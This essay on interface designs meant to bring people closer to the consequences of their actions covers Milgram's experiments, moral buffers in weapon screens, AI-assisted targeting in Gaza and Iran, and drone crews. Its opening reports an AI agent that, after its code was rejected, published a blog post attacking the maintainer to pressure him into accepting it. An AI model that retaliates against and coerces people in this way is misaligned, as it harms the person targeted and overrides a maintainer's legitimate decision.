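# Interface designs meant to bring people closer to the consequences of their actions

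## How screens and machines separate people from the harm they do

People who act through a screen or a machine often do not see the people they affect. When a clerk rejects a claim, a moderator closes an account, or a crew fires a missile from another continent, the person at the other end appears as a name, a number or a shape. Designers have tried to narrow this gap by changing the interface. Some show a picture of the affected person. Others add a confirmation step, preview the consequences, or require the user to sign or explain the decision. These designs are all based on the premise that distance weakens restraint and that an interface can restore some of it.

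A case from February 2026 shows an extreme separation between a person and their machine's actions. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. Such agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or sending messages. Simon Willison (2026) noted that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The person who had set the agent running then came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that this operator described the project as a "social experiment", claimed neither to have commissioned the post nor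 to have read it before it was published, and apologised.

If that account is true (it rests on an anonymous person's word), a picture of Shambaugh could not have stopped the post, because the operator never had to choose whether to publish it. Leaving the agent running afterward is harder to excuse, because by then anyone could read the attack. In a later entry, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh remarked that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after publication.

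The operator had very little *moral proximity*, the term used here for how directly a person perceives and feels the effect of their own action on those it touches. Low moral proximity makes it easier to stop blaming oneself. The psychologist Albert Bandura called the ways in which people switch off self-blame while doing harm *moral disengagement*. In his theory most people have moral standards and hold back from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it, but this restraint works only when something activates it. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, locates four points at which it can fail:

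- the act, which people justify as serving a good cause, rename in milder words, or compare with something worse;
- their own part in it, which they shift to a superior or spread across a group;
- the consequences, which they ignore, play down or misread;
- the victims, whom they regard as less than human or blame for their own suffering.

Screens most obviously affect how people see the consequences of their actions. Bandura holds that people harm others more easily when the suffering is out of sight and when the act is far from its effect in space and time. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, applied this idea to engineering with the concept of a moral buffer, a device or procedure that lets users distance themselves from the harm they cause. But Bandura considers justification, euphemism and flattering comparison together the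 most powerful means of disengagement. These change how people see the act itself, so a picture of the victim may not weaken them. For example, someone convinced that an experiment is worthwhile can look at the face of the person it hurt and remain convinced.

Automation can also lead people to do harm even when they care a great deal about those affected. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for contrary evidence. Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people watched a set of gauges while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid telling them what to do. When the aid was wrong, 39 of the 40 participants followed it, although they could have checked other indications that contradicted it.

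### What Milgram's experiments say about distance

The usual evidence for the premise comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 and described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). A participant, the "teacher", read word pairs to a "learner" and was told to give him an electric shock for each mistake, moving up one switch each time on a panel of thirty that ran from 15 to 450 volts. If the participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. The learner was an actor and received no shocks.

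Milgram then brought the learner closer in four steps, with forty new participants at each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, a statistical synthesis of the whole series, list how many went to the last switch:

| Condition | What reached the participant | Went to 450 volts | Refused at some point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote | Pounding on the wall at 300 volts, silence after 315 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 35% |
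| Voice feedback | Complaints and screams through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 37.5% |
| Proximity | The learner in the same room, seen and heard | 16 of 40 (40%) | 60% |
| Touch-proximity | The same, and from 150 volts the participant had to force the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | 70% |

Cummings, applying Milgram's obedience results to interface design, writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, against 35% when he was remote. The 35% is correct, but the 70% comes from the condition in which participants had to touch the learner. When they could see and hear him without touching him, 60% refused. The error matters for designers because an ordinary screen can convey sight and sound but not physical contact.

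In Milgram's obedience experiments, one fewer participant in forty went to the highest shock when the learner could be heard screaming than when he only pounded on the wall. Putting him in the same room reduced the number by another nine. In a pilot study where the learner did not protest, virtually everyone went to the highest shock, despite labels on the control panel that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". Milgram had expected the labels to hold people back. In another pilot, participants could dimly see the learner through silvered glass. Many turned their heads away, sometimes awkwardly, and kept pressing the switches. One explained that he had not wanted to see the consequences of what he had done. The view of the learner held back only people who looked.

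The four conditions are limited evidence, because each had only forty participants and Milgram ran them one after another instead of assigning people to them at random within a single experiment. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 conditions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the end, and tested fourteen features of the set-up. Proximity to the learner was among the eight that made a reliable difference. However, the evidence on proximity still comes from the same few groups, because in every condition outside these four the learner sat behind the wall and cried out.

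Sixty years after Milgram, the Polish psychologists Dolinski and Grzyb ran a better test. They randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements, with the learner and the experimenter each either in the participant's room or elsewhere, and for ethical reasons stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), a university release carried by Medical Xpress, reports that 57 of 80 people (71%) obeyed every order with the learner in the room, and 70 of 80 (88%) did with the learner elsewhere. The direction agrees with Milgram's, and random assignment makes it much harder to attribute the difference to something else. But most people obeyed every order even with the learner in the room. The experimenter's location mattered nearly as much, with 69 of 80 obeying fully when he was present and 59 of 80 when he was absent. Showing the victim on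 a display does not remove the influence of a manager who is in the room.

Other conditions in the synthesis by Haslam and colleagues complicate the premise. When the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, only 3 of 20 people went to 450 volts, even though the wall was still there. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that the learner's identity can matter more than the wall. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only read out the words, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Of Milgram's arrangements, this is the most similar to a person setting an agent running. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, with nobody urging them to raise it, 1 of 40 went to the top. The experiments therefore measure how far closeness helps people resist an order. A lot of harm done through screens comes from haste, anger or inattention, with no order involved.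 Applying Milgram's results to those cases is an assumption, and each design needs its own evidence to support it.

Milgram offered six explanations for the effect of closeness, and a screen can reproduce some better than others. Seeing the learner aroused sympathy, whereas in the remote condition, Milgram wrote, the suffering was "apprehended but not felt". A visible learner was also harder to put out of mind, and participants could more easily connect the switch with the cry. A good picture or simulation might partly reproduce these three effects. A photograph cannot reproduce the next two, which depended on the learner being in the room. Milgram suspected that people find it harder to hurt someone who is watching them, and the learner could also become an ally against the experimenter. Milgram also suggested that people learn not to hurt others in face-to-face life and may not extend the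 habit to people far away, which leaves open whether a face on a screen counts as near.

### Four families of design and three ways they could work

The designs fall into four groups. A *victim-salient display* shows the person or animal who may be affected, such as by putting a patient's photograph next to an X-ray. *Friction* is any extra step, delay or effort placed before an action. Engineers call it a *forcing function* when it blocks the action until the user does something specific, such as typing the name of the file to be deleted. A *consequence preview* shows the user a picture, simulation or summary of what an action will do before they take it. An *accountability prompt* is a request that the user sign for, justify or explain an action to someone who may judge it. Products can combine these designs. For example, a box that lists the 4,000 people about to receive an email and requires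 the sender to type "4,000" is both a preview and a forcing function.

Any of the four might reduce harm by giving the user information. The clearest example in Cummings's paper is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987, technicians could enter wrong data, correct it so that the display looked right, and then start a treatment at a lethal dose. The only sign of this on the screen was an obscure code, "Malfunction 54". The technicians needed a display that reported the dose, and the overdoses can be explained without supposing that they cared too little about their patients.

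A design might instead draw the user's attention to something they already know. One of Milgram's participants said afterwards that "you really begin to forget that there's a guy out there". He knew the learner was there, because he had watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair shortly before, but he had been concentrating on reading the words and pressing the switches. A pause or an extra question could bring the other person back to mind, though the effect would fade with repetition as users became habituated to it.

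A design might also make the user feel for the person affected, and only this restores moral proximity in the strict sense. Someone who cancels a command after a preview shows that it will delete a colleague's work may have felt nothing for the colleague. The result is the same for the colleague, but the difference matters a great deal to the designer, because a plain number can inform the user and a delay can make the user more attentive without a photograph of anyone's face. To find out whether the face has an effect, a trial has to compare the design with a version that gives the same facts and takes the same time but leaves out the face. A comparison with the old screen cannot separate the effects of information, attention and feeling.

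Accountability prompts fit this scheme least well. They may make people pay attention to what they are doing, but they do so by raising the prospect of judgment, usually by a supervisor or an auditor and seldom by the person harmed. Citing a 1970 experiment by Harvey Tilker, Bandura writes that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm they inflict. If that holds for software, requiring a signature is least effective on screens that hide the harm, which is where designers most want to require one.

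### Four levels of outcome

Studies of these designs measure different things, and a design that does well on one measure may not do well on another. The results fall into four levels: what people report feeling, what they say they would do, what they are observed to do, and how much harm occurs.

Milgram's work illustrates how much people's feelings and intentions can differ from their behaviour. Participants who obeyed to the end did so despite their distress, and reported slightly more tension at the worst moment than those who refused. When Milgram described the experiment to 110 people who had not taken part, all of them predicted that they would break off. Psychiatrists whom he asked about other people expected roughly one person in a thousand to reach the last switch, but 26 of 40 participants reached it in the remote condition. Milgram concluded that "subjective feelings are largely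 irrelevant" as long as people do not turn them into action. His experiments could not measure harm to the learner, since the shocks that participants believed they were giving him were not real.

Changing behaviour may also fail to reduce harm. A user who cancels a cruel message may send it by another route an hour later. A doctor who spends longer on each scan may find no more disease, or may find more but reach fewer patients that day. Friction also stops useful actions, and a count of cancelled orders does not include the harm caused by delayed treatment. Most researchers understandably do not measure harm, because doing so is slow and expensive. A result about behaviour is still much more useful than one about feelings, provided that the behaviour is the harmful act itself and not a proxy such as seconds spent looking at a screen.

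Here, a *ritual* is a step that people perform, however solemn or moving, that changes neither their behaviour nor the harm. A confirmation box that users click without reading is a ritual, and so is a photograph that brings tears but alters no decision. A design that nobody has properly tested does not count as a ritual, because its effect is unknown. Milgram's procedure included an untested step of this kind. Participants had to announce the voltage aloud before each shock, which continually reminded them how severe the shocks were becoming. In the remote condition, 26 people announced every level up to 450 volts and pressed the switch each time. Perhaps more would have done so without the announcement, but nobody can tell because Milgram had no group that skipped it.

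## Weapon control screens and the idea of the moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, developed the idea of the moral buffer for weapons controlled from a computer screen. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) discusses weapons that need human input only when their goal changes, and notes that swarms of such weapons would further reduce people's role in the decision. Her 2006 paper gives the full argument.

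When Cummings wrote, the US military had missiles that could hit a target from more than 1,000 miles away and was developing weapons that an operator could redirect in flight within minutes. She thinks this distance probably weakens the operator's sense of accountability. Besides Milgram's experiments, she relies on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who reports virtually no cases of people refusing to fire from far away but a significant number among soldiers fighting hand to hand. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because missile crews and infantry also differ in their training and in the danger they face.

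Grossman uses the term "mechanical distancing" for the effect of having a video screen or thermal sight between a person and the target. Cummings adds that many weapon controls had come to look like popular video games, and she expects this to make users more detached.

Cummings also discusses the authority of the machine, noting that people tend to treat computers as if they had intentions, especially when the automation acts alone and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight computers. Friedman and Millet interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that even these experienced users held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Cummings infers from this that an operator can pass responsibility to the machine, and that commanders may then redirect weapons within minutes, without the deliberation that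 months of planning used to bring. This last inference is the weakest, because the students were assigning blame for errors in an interview, and an officer who would blame a computer afterwards may not be any readier to fire beforehand.

Cummings describes the moral buffer as related to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinct from it. A buffer is something outside the person, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who is responsible and through which the internal process of disengagement can occur. If she is right, a designer could look for buffers in a product before anyone has misused it. The distinction is not sharp, however, because the ways of disengaging that Bandura lists already include shifting responsibility to a superior. Cummings mainly adds that a computer can take the superior's place.

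Her use of Milgram depends on that substitution, because she says the users she has in mind are decision makers with their own authority. His results apply to them only if the computer's recommendation influences them somewhat as the experimenter's orders influenced his participants. That is plausible, but she offers no direct evidence for it.

### The dog, the ten-second veto and the APACHE score

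The example Cummings ties most closely to a design choice is a military tool for planning missile missions. Planners used it to commit weapons worth millions of dollars and to schedule ships, planes and troops, and its help icon was a happy, cute dog. Cummings argues that the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She anticipates the objection that a cheerful picture relieves stress, and replies that making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to relieve it. Neither claim is backed by data. The designers could easily have tested the dog's effect by giving half the planners a question mark instead and comparing the plans.

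Her second case is the Patriot, an air-defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. (Cummings dates the war to 2004, but the Army report she cites is from 2003.) The displays were confusing and often wrong, the crews lacked training, and they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Engineers call this management by exception, because the computer's solution stands unless someone objects. Cummings holds that the problem went beyond usability, but the facts she gives fit a usability explanation well. The crews needed a correct display and more time. They already had every reason to avoid killing their own side, so it is hard to see how stronger feelings about the pilots would have helped.

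APACHE, a scoring system used in hospitals, fits Cummings's theory better. It estimates when an illness has reached the stage where further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to consult it when considering whether to withdraw life support, and its predictions are more reliable for groups of patients than for individuals. Cummings worries that a long record of accurate recommendations could lead overworked staff to treat the score as the default. A doctor could then say that the computer had made the decision. Unlike the Patriot crews, these doctors face a painful choice and have a motive to hand it over. But the excuse is hypothetical. Cummings reports no hospital where staff used the score this way and no comparison of decisions made with and without it.

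Her case is therefore an argument from analogy. It draws on obedience experiments, military history, cockpit studies and interviews with students, but includes no experiment showing that people make different decisions when they use different weapon interfaces. The moral buffer may still be real, but her papers don't show how large the effect is or whether changing a screen would reduce it.

By contrast, *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) suggests that people who work closely with autonomous weapons may become "morally enmeshed" with them and feel responsible for what the weapons do. Alexander compares the operator to a Marine company commander, who cannot control each Marine in the field but is still morally responsible for what they do. If a weapon's actions broke the laws of war, its operator might suffer moral injury, meaning lasting damage to the conscience from taking part in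 or failing to prevent a wrong. Alexander says that research on these effects is sparse and that his own article is theoretical. He and Cummings could both be right, since a person might fire more easily because of the screen and still feel guilty later, though only the easier firing matters for the people in the target area.

### Proposed remedies

Cummings cites a flight-simulation experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer automation errors, and asks how a design could create the same accountability. Her most concrete suggestion is to require as few people as possible for each decision. Research on "social loafing" indicates that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group. She suspects that a computer acts as one more member to whom the others can pass responsibility, but says this possibility needs study.

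Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the opposite approach of adding steps. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor", a program that an operator must work through before sending out an armed robot. The prototype has five stages:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the program checks these against a server.
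2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The screen shows each of the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time. These are the rules that state when the robot must use lethal force. The operator clicks to confirm each one and then sees related cases from the news, with a summary and the laws of war that apply.
4. The screen shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, which the operator must accept in the same way.
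5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

If the robot's own rules forbid it to fire during the mission, the design lets people override them, but only with difficulty. The operator would see an explanation of each rule that the shot would break and have to tick each one to acknowledge the violation, but would not have to give a reason for it. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, would have to enter a separate authorisation. The system would then immediately notify higher authorities, including military lawyers and international bodies. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override. An operator who wants to stop the robot from firing could do so immediately, without an explanation or a second person's authorisation.

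The best idea in the design is to add friction to the action that can kill someone while keeping stopping almost effortless. The Patriot crews had the reverse, since the machine's choice stood unless they objected within a few seconds.

It is unknown whether the advisor would change anyone's decision. The feasibility test showed only that the program displayed the right text. An experimenter played a naive user and logged in for two missions based on real events. In one, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the program correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on such targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. Arkin and colleagues wrote that experiments on whether advised users kept to the laws of war better than unadvised ones were still under way. Until such a comparison exists, typing a name could be a real check or a ritual. It may become a ritual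 for an operator who flies similar missions every week and sees much the same obligations each time. Another concern is that only the prototype's news cases might bring a victim to mind, and they describe victims of other people's actions.

The two-key rule also conflicts with Cummings's advice. A second key makes it harder for one reckless or mistaken person to break the rules, but it gives each keyholder someone else to rely on. Neither paper measures which effect is larger, but that probably depends on whether the second person examines the case independently or just trusts the first.

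Diplomats have considered the same screens as a question of human control. Puscas (2022) wrote *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises governments on arms control. She treats the interface as the operator's means of monitoring a weapon and, if necessary, deactivating it or taking over. This requires a usable interface and adequately trained operators. Both are harder to achieve with weapons that use machine learning, because operators may trust them too much or too little, and because a system that keeps learning after delivery can make earlier training out of date. Puscas recommends that designers plan for the person and the AI as a team, and that training help operators build an accurate picture of how the system behaves. She also discusses dashboards that show part of the AI's reasoning, but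 warns that they add complexity, which can compromise the control they are meant to support. Her key findings concern what operators understand and can do, and don't address how they perceive the people who may be hit.

By 2019 Cummings herself doubted that a person watching the screen could do much good at the last moment. Some weapons carry cameras that send pictures until impact, giving the operator a brief chance to redirect them if the target turns out to be wrong. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that these operators have too little time and too much information, and their judgment is affected by stress and bias. Remote crews are free from physical danger but still face these problems. She considers this kind of oversight "very far from meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners want the law to require.

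She proposes instead that senior people certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and that engineers prove an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already outperforms pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets, and that the remaining mistakes come from people who enter the wrong data or choose the wrong target. Her example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists after faulty maps and a flawed review produced the wrong coordinates. Certification would take place far from the cockpit and the screen, and would depend on how carefully people approve targets.

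### How long people review targets that a machine recommends

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account of Lavender, an AI system that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said that people normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Common Dreams quoted an officer called B., who said that early checks for errors were later reduced to confirming that the target was a man, often by his voice. B. said he approved dozens of targets a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said that permission to bomb still required a further examination, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole process.

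The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account, telling the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It also denied that analysts skip an independent examination of each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF described Lavender as a database, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Fortune (2024) cautioned that it could not verify the unnamed sources. The 20-second figure therefore rests on testimony from a few people inside the system. The IDF contests it, and no outside body has measured it.

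Even if the testimony is accurate, it doesn't explain why the checks were so short. Fifty of them would take about 17 minutes, so B. had time to look for longer unless other duties filled the shift. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. These could explain the short checks without a moral buffer. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* includes a remark, from a soldier interviewed by +972, that is closer to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer. The soldier said he had more trust in a statistical mechanism, and added, "The machine did it coldly." He seems to have found the machine's lack of feeling reassuring, but this one remark doesn't show that he would have decided differently without the machine.

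A second case comes from the United States, which began a war on Iran with Israel on 28 February 2026. American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described its display as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that show details such as coordinates and whether a site is friend or foe. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and to draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the software was writing the kind of text that a person is supposed to write in response to an accountability prompt, so that they think about the decision.

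In the same Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this means the work per target fell from more than a week of one person's time to about five minutes, assuming twelve-hour days. Sankar was promoting his product, and he was describing planning rather than the final review. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a less dramatic account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they say that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

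American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The parties differ about what went wrong:

| Who | Account |
| --- | --- |
| Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation | Old intelligence, compressed planning and cuts to civilian protection staff all contributed; some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information |
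| Palantir | The company is not responsible for the underlying data, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region | AI helps people process information quickly, and humans keep the final authority over what to attack |
| United Nations investigators | The US failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the failure "went beyond negligence" |
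| The Pentagon | The incident remains under investigation |

Cooper's account comes from The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), and the others from the Los Angeles Times. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. The officials said that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they were describing normal practice, which does not establish what happened at Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that a fuller check of the underlying intelligence is optional and that it is unclear whether anyone did one. More than 120 members of Congress asked in March whether a human had verified the target.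 None of these accounts includes how long anyone spent reviewing it.

Looking longer at the same record might not have saved the school. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Placing a recent image like that beside the target's label would have been a modest victim-salient display, and it might have worked simply by showing reviewers that the label was wrong.

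Minab also complicates the advice to involve fewer people. The officials described an accumulation of small decisions by many people, which fits Cummings's worry about shared responsibility. But the Pentagon had also cut the regional command's civilian protection team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. Involving fewer people may make each of them feel more responsible, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a playground. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the systems largely worked as programmed, while the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

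Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but Bloomberg did not report how many, or how many errors it missed.

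## What drone crews see of their targets, and what it changes

The school in Minab was on a target list because of an out-of-date record. Armed drone crews work from live video instead. They may watch one man for days, see his children come and go, and then watch his relatives carry out the body. If seeing the victim holds people back, these crews should be more reluctant to kill than anyone else who fights from a distance. Nobody designed drone warfare to test this, and there is no control group, but the evidence includes interviews, medical studies and official investigations.

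The Independent Medical Expert Group's *The Hazards, Risks and Adverse Health Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report to Britain's defence ministry, describes how Royal Air Force (RAF) crews fly the Reaper, a large armed drone based in the Middle East. The pilot sits in a cockpit in England or Nevada with an intelligence coordinator and a sensor operator, who works the camera and the laser that guides the missile. Senior colleagues watch the same pictures from the squadron's operations room, and an officer at the aircraft's base authorises the release of a weapon. But any member of the crew who recognises a child on the screen, or has another reason to stop, can call off a strike until a few seconds before impact.

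### What the video shows and hides

Pilots describe a detailed picture. *Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) cites a New York Times interview in which Colonel D. Scott Brenton said he saw mothers and fathers with their children and "kids playing soccer". According to another article it cites, the cameras can show individual faces.

The picture is often much worse than that. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* describes a drone following two SUVs and a pickup truck in Afghanistan before dawn, from nearly three miles up. At night crews rely on infrared cameras, which show heat instead of colour, and from a steep angle a person may appear as little more than a head and shoulders. This makes it hard to judge someone's age or tell a rifle from a tool.

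The crew hears the radio but nothing from the ground. In Milgram's experiments, the learner's screams alone made almost no difference to obedience, so the lack of sound may not reduce the crew's sympathy much. But they miss information, such as what people are saying or whether a child is crying.

Drone crews fill some of the gaps in what they see with reports from analysts known as screeners, who watch the same video, sometimes from another base, and describe what they think it shows. One of their standard labels is "military-aged male", which covers any man who looks old enough to fight. The label doesn't indicate whether he is fighting, but anyone who reads it without studying the picture starts from a category that sounds military.

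### Whether surveillance narrows moral distance

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, first sets out the case against killing through a screen. Aristotle held that people are fully responsible only if they act freely and know what they are doing. The men who bombed Hiroshima saw a blinding light and a mushroom cloud, and in one sense did not know what they had done. Coeckelbergh argues that a screen can have a similar effect by hiding the opponent's face and body, which make killing hard at close quarters. He adds that on the screen, someone the military has already marked appears as a target from the start, so the operator may never see them as simply a person and have the chance to feel sympathy.

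He then argues that surveillance partly undoes this. Crews spend far more time watching than firing, and as they watch they make up stories about the people below, who turn out to have families and daily routines much like their own. Coeckelbergh calls the result "empathic bridging". He cites a CIA drone operator who had dropped bombs without knowing whom he hit. With drones he could see men playing with their children and, after a strike, women weeping as others carried the bodies out of the house. Coeckelbergh thinks a camera meant for killing could help prevent it in this way.

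The interviews support the claim about feelings well enough, but they are much weaker evidence about decisions, because the operators quoted describe how it felt to kill and none describes refusing to carry out a strike. Coeckelbergh acknowledges the limits of relying on press interviews and concedes that the bridging does not seem to stop operators from killing. In a later essay he went further, writing that empathy "does provide a barrier to killing" even when the killing is remote. The evidence in his 2013 paper is too thin to support that claim. Much of what upset the CIA operator also came after the missile had landed, when it could affect only his next decision.

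The main objection to Coeckelbergh is that the same view can reduce people to patterns. Long surveillance records when a man leaves home, who visits him and which road he takes, and an analyst looking for insurgents will compare this with what insurgents do. Coeckelbergh accepts part of the objection, since he thinks the operator sees the person and the target at the same time. But his point about stories also supports it, because a crew that spends hours inventing a life for a stranger may imagine him as a father or as a fighter on his way to an ambush. The video is compatible with both stories, and which one the crew imagines probably depends a good deal on what it expects to see.

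### What watching does to the crews

If crews come to see their targets as people, killing them ought to have a lasting psychological effect on the crews. In *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Kelly quotes the epidemiologist Jean Lin Otto, who had expected drone pilots to have more mental health problems than other pilots. She reasoned that drone pilots "witness the carnage", whereas pilots of manned aircraft leave as soon as they can.

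Otto and Bryant Webber tested this using US Air Force medical records. Psychiatric News (2013) reports that they compared all 709 drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft on twelve mental health outcomes, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety. Before adjustment, 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6% of the others had at least one of these outcomes on record. After adjustment for age, length of service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems, the two groups did not differ significantly. Both had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole.

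This is weaker evidence against Otto's expectation than it looks. The Independent Medical Expert Group points out that only 82 of the 709 had flown only drones and had never deployed, and most of the rest had previously deployed as pilots of manned aircraft. Medical records also miss people who don't ask for help, and pilots have a strong reason not to ask, because those diagnosed with a mental disorder lose permission to fly, at least temporarily.

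Air Force records up to June 2019 cover many more people and include the rest of the crew. Compared with people in other Air Force jobs, drone pilots had a 56% lower rate of mental health diagnoses and behavioural problems, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments. Sensor operators and intelligence coordinators had about the same overall rate as other personnel, but a 32% higher rate of PTSD. These crew members watch the same video as the pilot, so the video alone can't explain the difference. Stricter selection of pilots might explain it, and so might pilots' fear of losing their jobs.

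Surveys avoid some of this problem because people can report symptoms anonymously or at least without seeing a doctor. In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 715 members of US drone crews who had seen at least one traumatic event as it happened, and 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for people who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, and for those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. This is the best evidence that what crews see affects them, but people who are already unwell may remember more deaths and feel guiltier about them. The survey also had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen a traumatic event.

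Smaller surveys elsewhere found little PTSD. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) found no probable cases among 40 British operators, although 30% had milder symptoms that were likely to affect their work, and 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. The operators filled in the questionnaires at an away day that included a briefing on stress, which may have made them more aware of their own. In Israel, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) covered 41 operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis.

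### Separating the images from the hours

Drone crews work long shifts at odd times, often in understaffed units, and then drive home to their families. Any of these conditions could make people ill even if they never saw an upsetting image. RAF crews worked six days on and three off, with shifts of 10 to 12 hours whose starting times often changed within the week.

Much of the exhaustion seems to come from working hours. In an American study of 296 operators described by the Independent Medical Expert Group, between 14% and 26% reported exhaustion, which they blamed on long hours, shift work, boredom and family problems rather than combat. In Phillips and colleagues' study, British operators also named shift patterns and the timing of the work most often as sources of stress. In the American medical records, drone pilots had a 32% higher rate of sleep disorders than other personnel, although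 pilots of manned aircraft also had a higher rate.

Post-traumatic symptoms are harder to attribute to one cause. Chappelle and colleagues found higher odds of these symptoms among people who worked 51 hours a week or more and among those who had seen more bystanders die. An earlier survey gave a similar result for hours. Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat* reports that the survey also found higher odds among people who had spent at least 25 months in the job. Time in the job doesn't help separate the causes, because a longer career brings both more tiredness and more deaths. These results don't show how much each cause contributes, but shift work looks like the larger cause of exhaustion, and the deaths of civilians probably add to post-traumatic symptoms in a minority of crew members.

 

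Diagnoses may also miss moral injury, the kind of harm that matters most here. The Independent Medical Expert Group regards it as a distinct feature of the job, because crews kill without risk to themselves after watching their targets' family life in detail. *The Distance Paradox*, an article in an RAF journal, calls this closeness visual intimacy and notes that snipers and some other troops experience it too. The medical group cites studies of Vietnam and Iraq veterans in which killing predicted severe post-traumatic symptoms, sometimes years later. Those veterans were not drone crews, and the group recommended a long-term study to find out whether the same applies to drone crews.

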